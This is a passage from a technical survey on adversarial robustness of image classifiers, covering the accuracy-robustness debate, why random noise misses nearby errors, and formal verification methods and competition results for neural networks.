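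Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of real images do not overlap as they do in the constructed distribution, where the same input can have either label. They measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

| Collection | Usual limit on changes | Smallest distance between a test picture and a training picture of another class |
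|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Between training pictures, the distances were similar once they had set aside a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures.

Separation of this kind lets a classifier be both perfect and robust. Suppose that possible inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses the class of the nearest possible input. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog by less than r, the result is still less than r from the original picture and more than r from any possible input of another class, so the classifier still answers "dog". For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.1, three times the usual limit on changes.

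The weak point is the phrase "any two possible inputs", because Yang and colleagues measured only the pictures in the collections. They acknowledge that closer pairs might exist but be too rare to appear there. The ideal classifier also requires every possible picture of a dog, while a real one is built from only the training pictures. A new picture of a dog may well be closer in pixel values to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog.

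Trained networks fall well short of this ideal. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 93.8% and a robust accuracy of zero, while their most robust version, trained with TRADES, reached 84.5% and 48.6%. They attributed the shortfall to the training methods, because the robust networks did much better on training pictures than on new ones. To test this, they added dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. On the house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both figures rose, an unavoidable trade-off cannot have been what limited that network.

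Yang and colleagues make a good case that nothing in these datasets forces a choice between accuracy and robustness at the usual perturbation limits. This conflicts little with the position of Tsipras and colleagues, who had allowed for that possibility. They pointed out that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, current models may get their last few points of accuracy from fragile features, and would lose those points when robust training removes the features. The nearly six-point gap in ordinary accuracy between the best ordinary models and the leading robust one on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, but the gap may not be permanent.

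### Whether natural images escape the theorems

A stronger theorem than the one for spheres applies even to perfect classifiers. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, set out the version that Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2019. Inputs are points in a cube with sides of length 1, and U is the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 would mean that it is spread evenly. If the classifier gives the class less than half of the cube, the chance that a random member is misclassified, or has a differently labelled point within Euclidean distance ε, is at least

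1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 changes it by 1.74 in Euclidean distance. With U = 1, the formula gives a more than 99.99% chance that some change of this size alters the classifier's answer. This applies even to a perfect classifier, because the theorem covers every change of answer, including those where the correct answer changes too.

Whether the theorem sets any limit depends on U. If the pictures in a class occupy only a tiny part of the cube, their density is enormous and the formula gives a negative number, which sets no limit. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much space real classes take up by fitting the smallest box they could around all the pictures in each class, with its sides aligned to the main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the box for an average class had a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷.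 At the density this implies, the theorem sets no limit unless the typical change is at least about half of the full range of every pixel value. The attacks in their experiments needed changes of a few hundredths at most.

The boxes were relatively even smaller at higher resolutions, and the result was similar for photographs of food and for AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them. The exact volumes are uncertain because measuring a box in so many dimensions takes tens of thousands of pictures per class, and the researchers produced most of these by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. The true classes may be less compact, but their volumes would have to be larger by hundreds of orders of magnitude before the theorem applied to small changes.

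Robustness is not guaranteed even when the theorem does not apply. According to a 2023 result by Pal, Sulam and Vidal, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is compact in this sense, and one must exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues considered the second condition too hard to check for real pictures, so they tested trained networks instead.

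They resized each collection to several resolutions and trained 16 models at each resolution, one for each pairing of four network designs with one of three defences or no defence. The table gives the size of change that was enough to fool the most robust model in each case on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The change per value is the square root of the average squared change, and the Euclidean distance is the same change measured over the whole picture.

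| Pictures | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Euclidean distance, 64 × 64 | Euclidean distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.026 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.008 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At the higher resolution, an attacker could succeed with a much smaller change to each pixel. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, and the total distance to an error increased. In the cube theorem, the Euclidean distance that suffices to reach an error does not depend on the number of values if U stays the same. When Tanay and Griffin tested enlarged digits, the change per pixel stayed the same. The deep networks fell between these two patterns, so neither account predicts their behaviour.

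The change per value fell most for the AI-generated pictures, where the classes differ only in the faint traces each program leaves. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that high resolution may do more harm when a model must rely on such weak clues. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional space, the structure of real images or the design of the networks.

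## Why random perturbations miss errors that a search finds

To look for errors close to a model's test inputs, a tester could add random noise to each input and see whether the answer changes. This takes little compute and requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it can miss errors that are very close. Szegedy and colleagues' digit-recognition network misclassified every picture after changes found by search, but only 5% of pictures after random noise about five times as large.

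### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

Suppose a model classifies an input x correctly and its decision boundary near x is flat, at distance ε from x. Every point beyond the boundary is an error. If a tester picks random points from a ball of radius δ > ε around x, the chance that each point is an error is the fraction of the ball's volume in the cap-shaped slice beyond the boundary.

To find a limit on the size of the cap, let x be the origin and let z₁ measure how far a point z lies in the direction of the boundary. The cap contains the points with ‖z‖ ≤ δ and z₁ ≥ ε. If p is the point on the boundary nearest to x, then for every z in the cap

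‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2εz₁ + ε² ≤ δ² − 2ε² + ε² = δ² − ε².

The cap therefore fits inside half of a smaller ball, which has its centre at p and a radius of √(δ² − ε²). In n dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so

chance of an error ≤ ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove the same bound in the same way.

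If the noise extends five times as far as the distance to the boundary, ε²/δ² is 0.04. The chance that a random point is an error is then at most 48% in two dimensions, and at most about 3 × 10^−28 for a CIFAR-10 image, where n = 3,072. At a billion random points a second, finding an error in that image would take at least 100 billion years on average.

The chance is so small because a random change spreads its length over all n directions, and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. The change typically moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by about 1/√n of its length, or 1/55 for CIFAR-10.

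### Why following the gradient works

A model with a flat boundary computes f(x) = w·x + b and bases its answer on the sign. The gradient of f is w, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Changing the input by

−f(x)w/‖w‖²

makes f exactly zero, so a single step reaches the nearest point on the boundary. None of its length is wasted on other directions.

The boundary of a neural network is not exactly flat, so one step may not reach it. *DeepFool* (2015) describes a search that treats the boundary as flat, takes the step, recalculates the gradient at the new point and repeats. The search may not find the smallest possible change, but according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), it finds smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method.

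Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered a case between random noise and a full search, in which an attacker can search only among combinations of m randomly chosen directions. If the boundary is nearly flat, the closest error this attacker can reach is about √(n/m) times as far away as the nearest error overall, where n is the number of input dimensions. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has n = 150,528. With a single random direction, the attacker would have to go roughly 388 times as far as the nearest error, but with m equal to 1% of n, only ten times as far.

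They checked this formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and between 1% and 25% of the directions. The average distances were within 10% of the prediction, which suggests the boundaries were close to flat near these images.

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) found the same dependence on √n for several kinds of noise besides noise drawn from a ball. But they also point out that if a classifier uses only one input value and the noise changes every value independently by up to a set amount, random noise causes an error about as easily as a search finds one.

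### An experiment with 2,000 random changes per image

Sutton and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class tasks, such as telling cats from aeroplanes, and trained a network for each. For every image that a network classified correctly, they calculated the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 Euclidean distances in that direction, up to 5. If the network's answer changed, they recorded the shortest distance that changed it as ε.

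They then tested each of these images with 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball, setting its radius to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times ε. An image counted as flipped if any of the 2,000 changes altered the network's answer.

Across the nine tasks in the summary, median test accuracy was 95.8%, and a search found changes that caused misclassification in a median of 90% of the correctly classified test images. The table shows how many of those images the model also misclassified after random changes, alongside the bound for a flat decision boundary.

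| Radius of the noise | Bound on the chance that any of 2,000 changes crosses | Images flipped (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2ε | about 10^−189 | 0.17% |
| 5ε | 6 × 10^−25 | 2.6% |
| 10ε | 0.02% | 40.6% |

At five times the distance of the change found by search, 2,000 random perturbations still caused no error on about 97% of the images. But they caused errors far more often than the bound allows, so something in the calculation does not match the experiment.

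One likely reason is that the recorded ε is too large. The search followed a single gradient direction without recalculating it, so it may have missed closer errors in other directions. It also tried distances about 0.02 apart, so it would record a much closer error as 0.02 away. In more than half of the 45 tasks, some test images (at most 0.26%) changed predicted label under noise of radius ε, which would be impossible if ε were the true distance to the nearest error.

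The boundary may also curve around some images, which would put more of the ball on the wrong side. Either could explain the excess, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Random changes were even worse at finding errors on larger images. Sutton and colleagues tested two existing ImageNet networks on 20,480 photographs and counted any change in the predicted class, out of 1,000 possible classes.

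| | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Open to a searched change | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Flipped by random changes ten times as large | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Noise of up to five times the searched distance caused virtually no flips. The larger number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference from CIFAR-10, although the networks and tasks also differed.

### Errors in noise predict nearby errors

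These results seem to conflict with those of Ford and colleagues, who found that a model's errors on noisy images predict how close its nearest errors are. They added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The noise in the direction of a flat boundary then also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the boundary is at distance ε, the share of noisy copies that cross it is μ = Φ(−ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. Rearranging gives

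ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with σ = 0.1 and errors on 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, or about 39, so the errors the tester saw were about 167 times as far from the original as the nearest one.

To test the formula on neural networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, then used gradients to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with errors farther away than predicted.

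The formula's prediction can be misleading for a single image, because an estimate based on one wrong class does not show how close the errors of another class are. A network classified 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph with added noise (σ = 0.08) as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search that allowed any wrong class found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024.

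### Reconciling the two results

The two papers measure noise differently. Sutton and colleagues set the total length of the noise to a multiple of ε, so each value changes less as n grows. Ford and colleagues fix the noise per value, so the total length grows with √n. For a flat boundary, the chance of an error depends on how ε compares with the noise per value.

| Input values | Noise length, as a multiple of ε | ε, as a multiple of the noise per value | Noisy copies that are errors |
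|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 5 | 11.1 | under 10^−27 |
| 3,072 | 24 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 150,528 | 10 | 38.8 | under 10^−328 |
| 150,528 | 167 | 2.33 | 1% |

On a photograph with 150,528 values, random noise ten times as large as a searched change still moves the image far too little in the direction of the boundary to cross it. For one random change in 2,000 to cross a flat boundary, the noise would have to be about 17 times as long as ε on a CIFAR-10 picture and about 118 times as long on the larger photograph.

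Ford and colleagues' formula can also be applied to two pictures from Sutton and colleagues' experiment. For a cat, the recorded searched change had length 1.94, and 83 of the 2,000 random changes ten times as long made the network wrong. If the boundary were flat, that error rate would put it 0.61 from the picture. For an aeroplane, the searched change had length 0.39 and four of the 2,000 random changes caused errors, which gives a distance of 0.20. Both estimates are well below the length of the searched change. This fits the explanation that the search overestimated the distance, though a curved boundary could produce the same numbers.

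Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which noise finds errors easily in any number of dimensions. Two classes each fill half of a ball of radius 1, separated by a flat boundary. When the number of dimensions n is large, a typical point is about 1/√n from the boundary, and noise of length 1 moves it about that far toward or away from the boundary. About a quarter of the points end up on the wrong side, however large n is. Noise misses errors when the gap between the data and the boundary is small compared with the noise's total length but large compared with the noise added to each value.

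The findings differ more on training with noise. Ford and colleagues found that it moved errors further away, though less than adversarial training did. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, training with the strongest noise from a ball reduced median test accuracy from 95.8% to 84.6%, while the share of images for which a searched change could cause an error rose from 90% to 98%. That share counts any error up to 5 away in the gradient's direction, so it is weak evidence of whether the errors moved. The average length of the searched changes rose in some tasks and fell in others. Sutton and colleagues' measure of distance is less reliable because they searched in a single direction, which is a weaker method than the repeated search Ford and colleagues used.

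### What a noise test can establish

If a noise test finds errors in noisy copies of a picture, there must be other errors near those copies, whatever the shape of the boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of the copies are errors, and μ is below a half, then at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem concerns the noisy copies, so extending it to the original picture requires assuming that the boundary is roughly flat.

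A test that finds no errors is much weaker evidence. If the model makes no errors on N noisy copies of a picture, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate around that picture is at most about 3/N. If the decision boundary is flat, this limit implies a minimum distance from the picture to the boundary, shown here for σ = 0.1.

| Noisy copies without an error | Highest error rate | Minimum distance to a flat boundary |
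|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 0.45 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 0.58 |

Testing a million times as many noisy copies of a picture only about doubles the distance within which the tester can rule out errors. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. To rule out errors within that distance using noise with σ = 0.1, the tester would have to show that the error rate was below about 10^−67. Stronger noise helps, but Ford and colleagues calculate that even with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10^−15 for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. Actual error rates are far higher. For about 40% of test pictures, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.1 was wrong on at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies.

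If the decision boundary isn't flat, a noise test that finds no errors doesn't guarantee any minimum distance to the nearest error. For example, if a model's only errors near a CIFAR-10 picture filled a ball of radius 0.1 centred 0.2 away, a point chosen uniformly at random within distance 5 of the picture would land in that ball with a probability of about 10^−5219. No feasible noise test would find it. Some methods use noise to prove robustness, but they prove it for a new model that combines the original model's answers on many noisy copies of the input.

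Doing well on noise also doesn't mean a model can handle other changes. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ up to 0.4. Its accuracy on images with shot noise, the grain that appears in dim light, was 84.6%, compared with 59.3% for an ordinary network. But on images with severely reduced contrast, its accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

Noise tests are still useful for checking a gradient search, which can fail too. Some proposed defences make the gradient uninformative, so the search misses errors that are still there. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy on noisy pictures. That was reason to doubt the defences, because moving a roughly flat boundary further from the pictures would also have reduced errors in noise.

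The check can wrongly suggest that a network is not robust. An adversarially trained MNIST network was robust to small changes, but its accuracy under noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which undoes small changes but not large ones, so its decision boundary was far from flat.

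## Local robustness: checking every input near a known one

A noise test that finds no errors can't rule out an error on an untested input close to the picture. That requires verification, a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property on a whole set of inputs. But someone first has to state the property, and for most classifiers nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible input. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that image classification has no formal specification. The right label is the one a person would give, which no formula computes.

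Testing the inputs one at a time is also infeasible. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, it has 17 possible settings, which makes about 10^3780 pictures around a single original.

A model is locally robust at an input with a known label if it gives the same answer everywhere in a small region around that input. This definition assumes that the known label stays correct throughout the region. Local robustness is a precise property of the model, so it can be proved or refuted without labeling more pictures. Checking it covers far more than a test on a single input, but doesn't cover inputs far from any checked point.

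### Where the definition came from

Szegedy and colleagues had already searched for the smallest change that would fool a network. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, turned the idea into an explicit measure. They call a classifier f (x*, ε)-robust if

f(x) = f(x*) for every x with ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε,

and define its pointwise robustness at x* as the smallest ε at which this fails:

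ρ(f, x*) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x*, ε)-robust}.

Neither formula includes the correct label, so a model can be robust at an input it misclassifies. Robust accuracy also requires f(x*) to be correct.

Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that did not depend on any particular attack. Researchers often trained a network on the errors that one attack had found, then used the same attack to show that the network had improved. When Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on errors from Szegedy and colleagues' search, the network overfitted to that attack. It looked more robust when tested with the same search, but not when tested with Bastani and colleagues' own search.

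Their own method was not exact either. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. Bastani and colleagues searched only the region containing the original input, which is quick. A closer error might lie in another region, so their figure could overstate the true distance to the nearest error.

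Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues wanted a guarantee for individual decisions. In their method, the user chooses a region around an input and a set of manipulations, such as scratches or a changed camera angle. A program then divides the region into finite steps and searches them all. If the region contains an error, the program will find one, provided the method's assumptions hold.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues then presented an exact solver for ReLU networks in *Reluplex* (2017). They tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision, and it handled networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

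### What attacks and proofs can show

If an attack finds an error near an input, the model is not locally robust there, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered input. If the attack finds no error, a stronger attack might still find one. Only a proof can show that the region around the input contains no errors.

Over a whole test set, attacks therefore give an upper limit on robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower limit, called certified accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 57.19% of the test pictures correctly. For changes of up to 8/255, a verification program proved robustness on 35.49% of the pictures and ran out of time on 1.34%. It settled all the others, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%.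 The much higher 75.28% reported for the leading robust network is an upper limit based on attacks.

A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. A complete verifier always proves robustness or finds an error, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier is faster, but it may return "unknown" even when the model is robust.

### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

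h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

It answers "class A" if the score s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1 is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.2), h₁ is 0.8, h₂ is 0.4 and the score is 0.3, so the answer is A. Each of the two input values can now change by up to ε.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. The sum x₁ + x₂ can fall by at most 2ε, and the difference x₁ − x₂ can rise by at most 2ε, so

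h₁ ≥ 0.8 − 2ε, h₂ ≤ 0.4 + 2ε and s ≥ 0.3 − 4ε.

The last bound is positive when ε is below 0.075, which proves that the network is robust up to that point.

The true limit is twice as large. The calculation combined the lowest h₁, which needs a low x₁, with the highest h₂, which needs a high x₁, and no single input has both. Keeping the formulas instead of just their ranges avoids this mistake. As long as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and

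s = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 2x₂ − 0.1.

The x₁ terms cancel, so the lowest possible score is now 0.3 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is below 0.15. Within that distance x₁ − x₂ never falls below 0.1, so the formula applies throughout. At (0.6, 0.05) the score is zero and the answer is no longer A, so no method could prove a larger limit.

With ε = 0.1, a verifier that used only intervals would return "unknown" for a network that is in fact robust. In a network with many layers, the looseness in each layer's bounds carries into the next, and the final bounds can become too loose to prove robustness.

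### When a ReLU can switch on or off

Keeping the formulas gave an exact answer because neither ReLU could switch between passing on its input and returning zero. At the input (0.3, 0.3), the score is 0.5 and x₁ − x₂ is zero, so an arbitrarily small change to the input can switch h₂ on or off.

Linear relaxation deals with this by replacing the ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. If z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −2ε to 2ε, then ReLU(z) never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends, so

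ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2ε)/2.

Putting this upper limit in place of h₂ gives

s ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − ε − 0.1,

and the right-hand side is never less than 0.5 − 3ε. This proves robustness for ε below 0.167. Intervals alone give 0.5 − 4ε, or a limit of 0.125.

A branch-and-bound verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the region into cases. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 2x₂ − 0.1. Where x₁ < x₂, h₂ is zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.1. In both cases the score is at least 0.5 − 2ε, so the network is robust for ε below 0.25, which is the true limit.

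| Method | Limit proved at (0.6, 0.2) | Limit proved at (0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.15 | 0.167 |
| Branch-and-bound | 0.15 | 0.25 |

On a larger network, the verifier first applies the relaxation to the whole region. If the bound is too loose to prove the region safe, it picks a ReLU that could switch, splits the region in two and calculates new bounds for each part. It sets aside the parts it proves safe and keeps splitting the rest. For networks with few inputs, it can split the input ranges instead.

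Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints, by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and correcting them later. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that some ReLUs may need splitting to guarantee that Reluplex finishes, but many do not, which makes it efficient in practice.

### Why exact checking is hard

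If k ReLUs can each be on or off, a verifier may have to check up to 2^k cases. Better bounds can eliminate most of them, but every known method still takes a very large number of steps on some networks. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete. A fast method for all networks would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

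One of those is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". To turn a 3-SAT problem into a robustness problem, make each variable an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the condition above, include the term

ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For each input x, also include

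ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

which is 0 when x is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. None of these terms can be negative, so their total is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every condition holds.

The network answers "yes" if the total is zero and "no" otherwise. It answers "no" when every input is 0.5. Proving that the answer stays "no" when each input changes by up to 0.5 is the same as proving that the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

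This result concerns the hardest cases, and many others are easier. Ladner and colleagues' competition included 100 problems built in much the same way, with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. It replaces the network f with a classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common prediction.

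Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if f gives this answer with probability p, and p is above a half, then g's answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how far a picture is from the decision boundary of f, assuming that the boundary was flat. The formula doesn't need this assumption for g, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Moving the input a distance d straight towards a flat boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), and no other shape of boundary makes it fall faster. The probability reaches a half when d equals R.

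Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so users estimate it from a sample. If f gives the same answer on all 100,000 noisy copies, then by the rule of three, p is at least 99.997%, with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, R is then about 2.0. This covers every change of up to 8/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 picture, since those changes have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. If p is only 90%, R falls to 0.64.

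In their survey, Huang and colleagues distinguish guarantees that a property definitely holds from statistical guarantees, which come with a stated margin of error. Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee. There is a small chance, which the user sets in advance, that an unrepresentative sample made the certified radius too large.

The guarantee also applies only to g. The original network, f, may still make errors on inputs very close to x, so anyone who wants the protection has to use g, which runs f many times for each input. The method works for networks of any size or design because it needs only their outputs. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so g tends to make more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

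### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026, 13 verifiers competed in the main track on 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A new verifier, Vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Its developers had the AI programming tool Claude Code write it over two months.

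The 94% depends heavily on which problems were chosen. Nearly a third of them involve small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

| Problems | Parameters per network | Proofs | Errors found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
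| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| A large ImageNet network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard these verification problems are. Some of the problems for the large ImageNet network allow only a single pixel to change. For the vision transformers and CIFAR-100, the designers removed pictures that simple bounds could already verify, so the results understate how well verifiers do on ordinary pictures. All of these networks are still small by current standards, and exact verification remains infeasible for models with billions of parameters.

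The traffic-sign results also show high accuracy without robustness. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German road signs correctly, yet the verifier found errors in 36 of the 45 regions it checked and could not prove the other nine error-free.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks originally took between seconds and days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Much of the improvement came from splitting problems into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses an attack and linear relaxation but no splitting, produced only 54 of the 139 proofs.

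These problems also differ from local robustness because they cover wide ranges of inputs, not just those near a known one. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and engineers can write rules for wide ranges of them. Another set of problems in the competition requires proofs over every allowed state of a control system with two to six inputs. Local robustness is mainly useful where nobody can write such rules.

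Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, for example by adding a penalty based on its interval bounds. This usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, for input changes of up to 2/255.

| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Certified accuracy | 66.04% | 60.28% |
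| Verifier ran out of time | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Highest possible robust accuracy | 72.62% | 74.61% |

The wider network's lower certified accuracy doesn't show that it is less robust, because the verifier left more of its pictures undecided. How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. One set of competition problems contains networks that researchers had rewritten to be harder to verify while still computing the same function.

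Verifiers can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum returned 58, and α,β-CROWN returned one. A false proof is usually discovered only when another program finds a counterexample in the same region. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No one found a counterexample, but the problem set's designers had removed the pictures on which an attack succeeded, so the set is a weak check for false proofs.

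Many proofs treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results, which can change the answer for an input very close to the decision boundary. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### How the radius varies between inputs

Robust accuracy uses one radius for every input, so it does not show whether an input that passed would also have passed at twice that radius. Bastani and colleagues suggested reporting both the share of inputs that fail and the average distance from those inputs to their nearest error. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues looked at the whole distribution of distances.

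For each input, they used a complete verifier to find the critical ε, the largest change to each pixel value for which the network's answer provably stays correct. They searched by repeatedly narrowing a range. If the verifier proves robustness at one value of ε, the critical value is at least that high, and if it finds an error, the critical value is lower. They tested 12 ordinary networks for handwritten digits, using up to 100 training and 100 test pictures for each, and recorded ε in steps of 0.002.

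The ranking of the networks depended on the radius. The table compares two of them on training pictures that they classified correctly.

| Network | Robust at ε = 0.012 | Robust at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| "net" | 100% | 49% |
| "relu_4_1024" | 93% | 66% |

A developer who had checked only the smaller radius would have chosen "net", even though it is much less robust to larger changes.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues studied did not fit this pattern. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, found instead that the distances for correctly classified inputs followed an ordinary bell curve on most of their networks. With only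 about 100 pictures per network, a statistical test can miss a moderate departure from either shape. Neither curve is a safe basis for estimating how many unseen inputs have an error extremely close by.

Some pictures are fragile for many networks, but a picture's fragility also varies between networks. When Bosman and colleagues ranked the test pictures by critical ε for each network, the average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.39, where 1 would mean an identical order. For training pictures it was 0.55. The distributions of critical ε did not differ significantly between training and test pictures.

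Liu and colleagues proposed using the radius to decide whether to trust a deployed model's answer. They noticed that inputs a network gets wrong tend to be closer to an input where the answer changes than inputs it gets right. On one digit classifier, rejecting every input with a provable radius below 0.01 removed 75% of ordinary mistakes and at least 95% of the adversarial examples from each attack they tried, but it also removed 3% of correctly classified inputs.

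Complete verification was too slow for this, taking 11 seconds per query on a network with about 100 units. An incomplete verifier took less than a second, and the radii it proved were mostly between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. The method did less well on a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy, where pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method had almost the same radii as correctly classified ones. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the decision boundary, where the radius is small, but an attacker who knew about the check could counter it by moving the input further past the boundary.

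### Choosing the distance and the radius

A proof's usefulness depends on the region it covers. Bastani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20/255 per pixel value, while the vision-transformer problems in VNN-COMP 2026 allow 1/255. Ideally, the region would include every change that leaves the correct answer the same. Those changes differ from picture to picture, since a change that hardly affects a bold digit could erase a faint one, but researchers usually apply one limit to a whole dataset.

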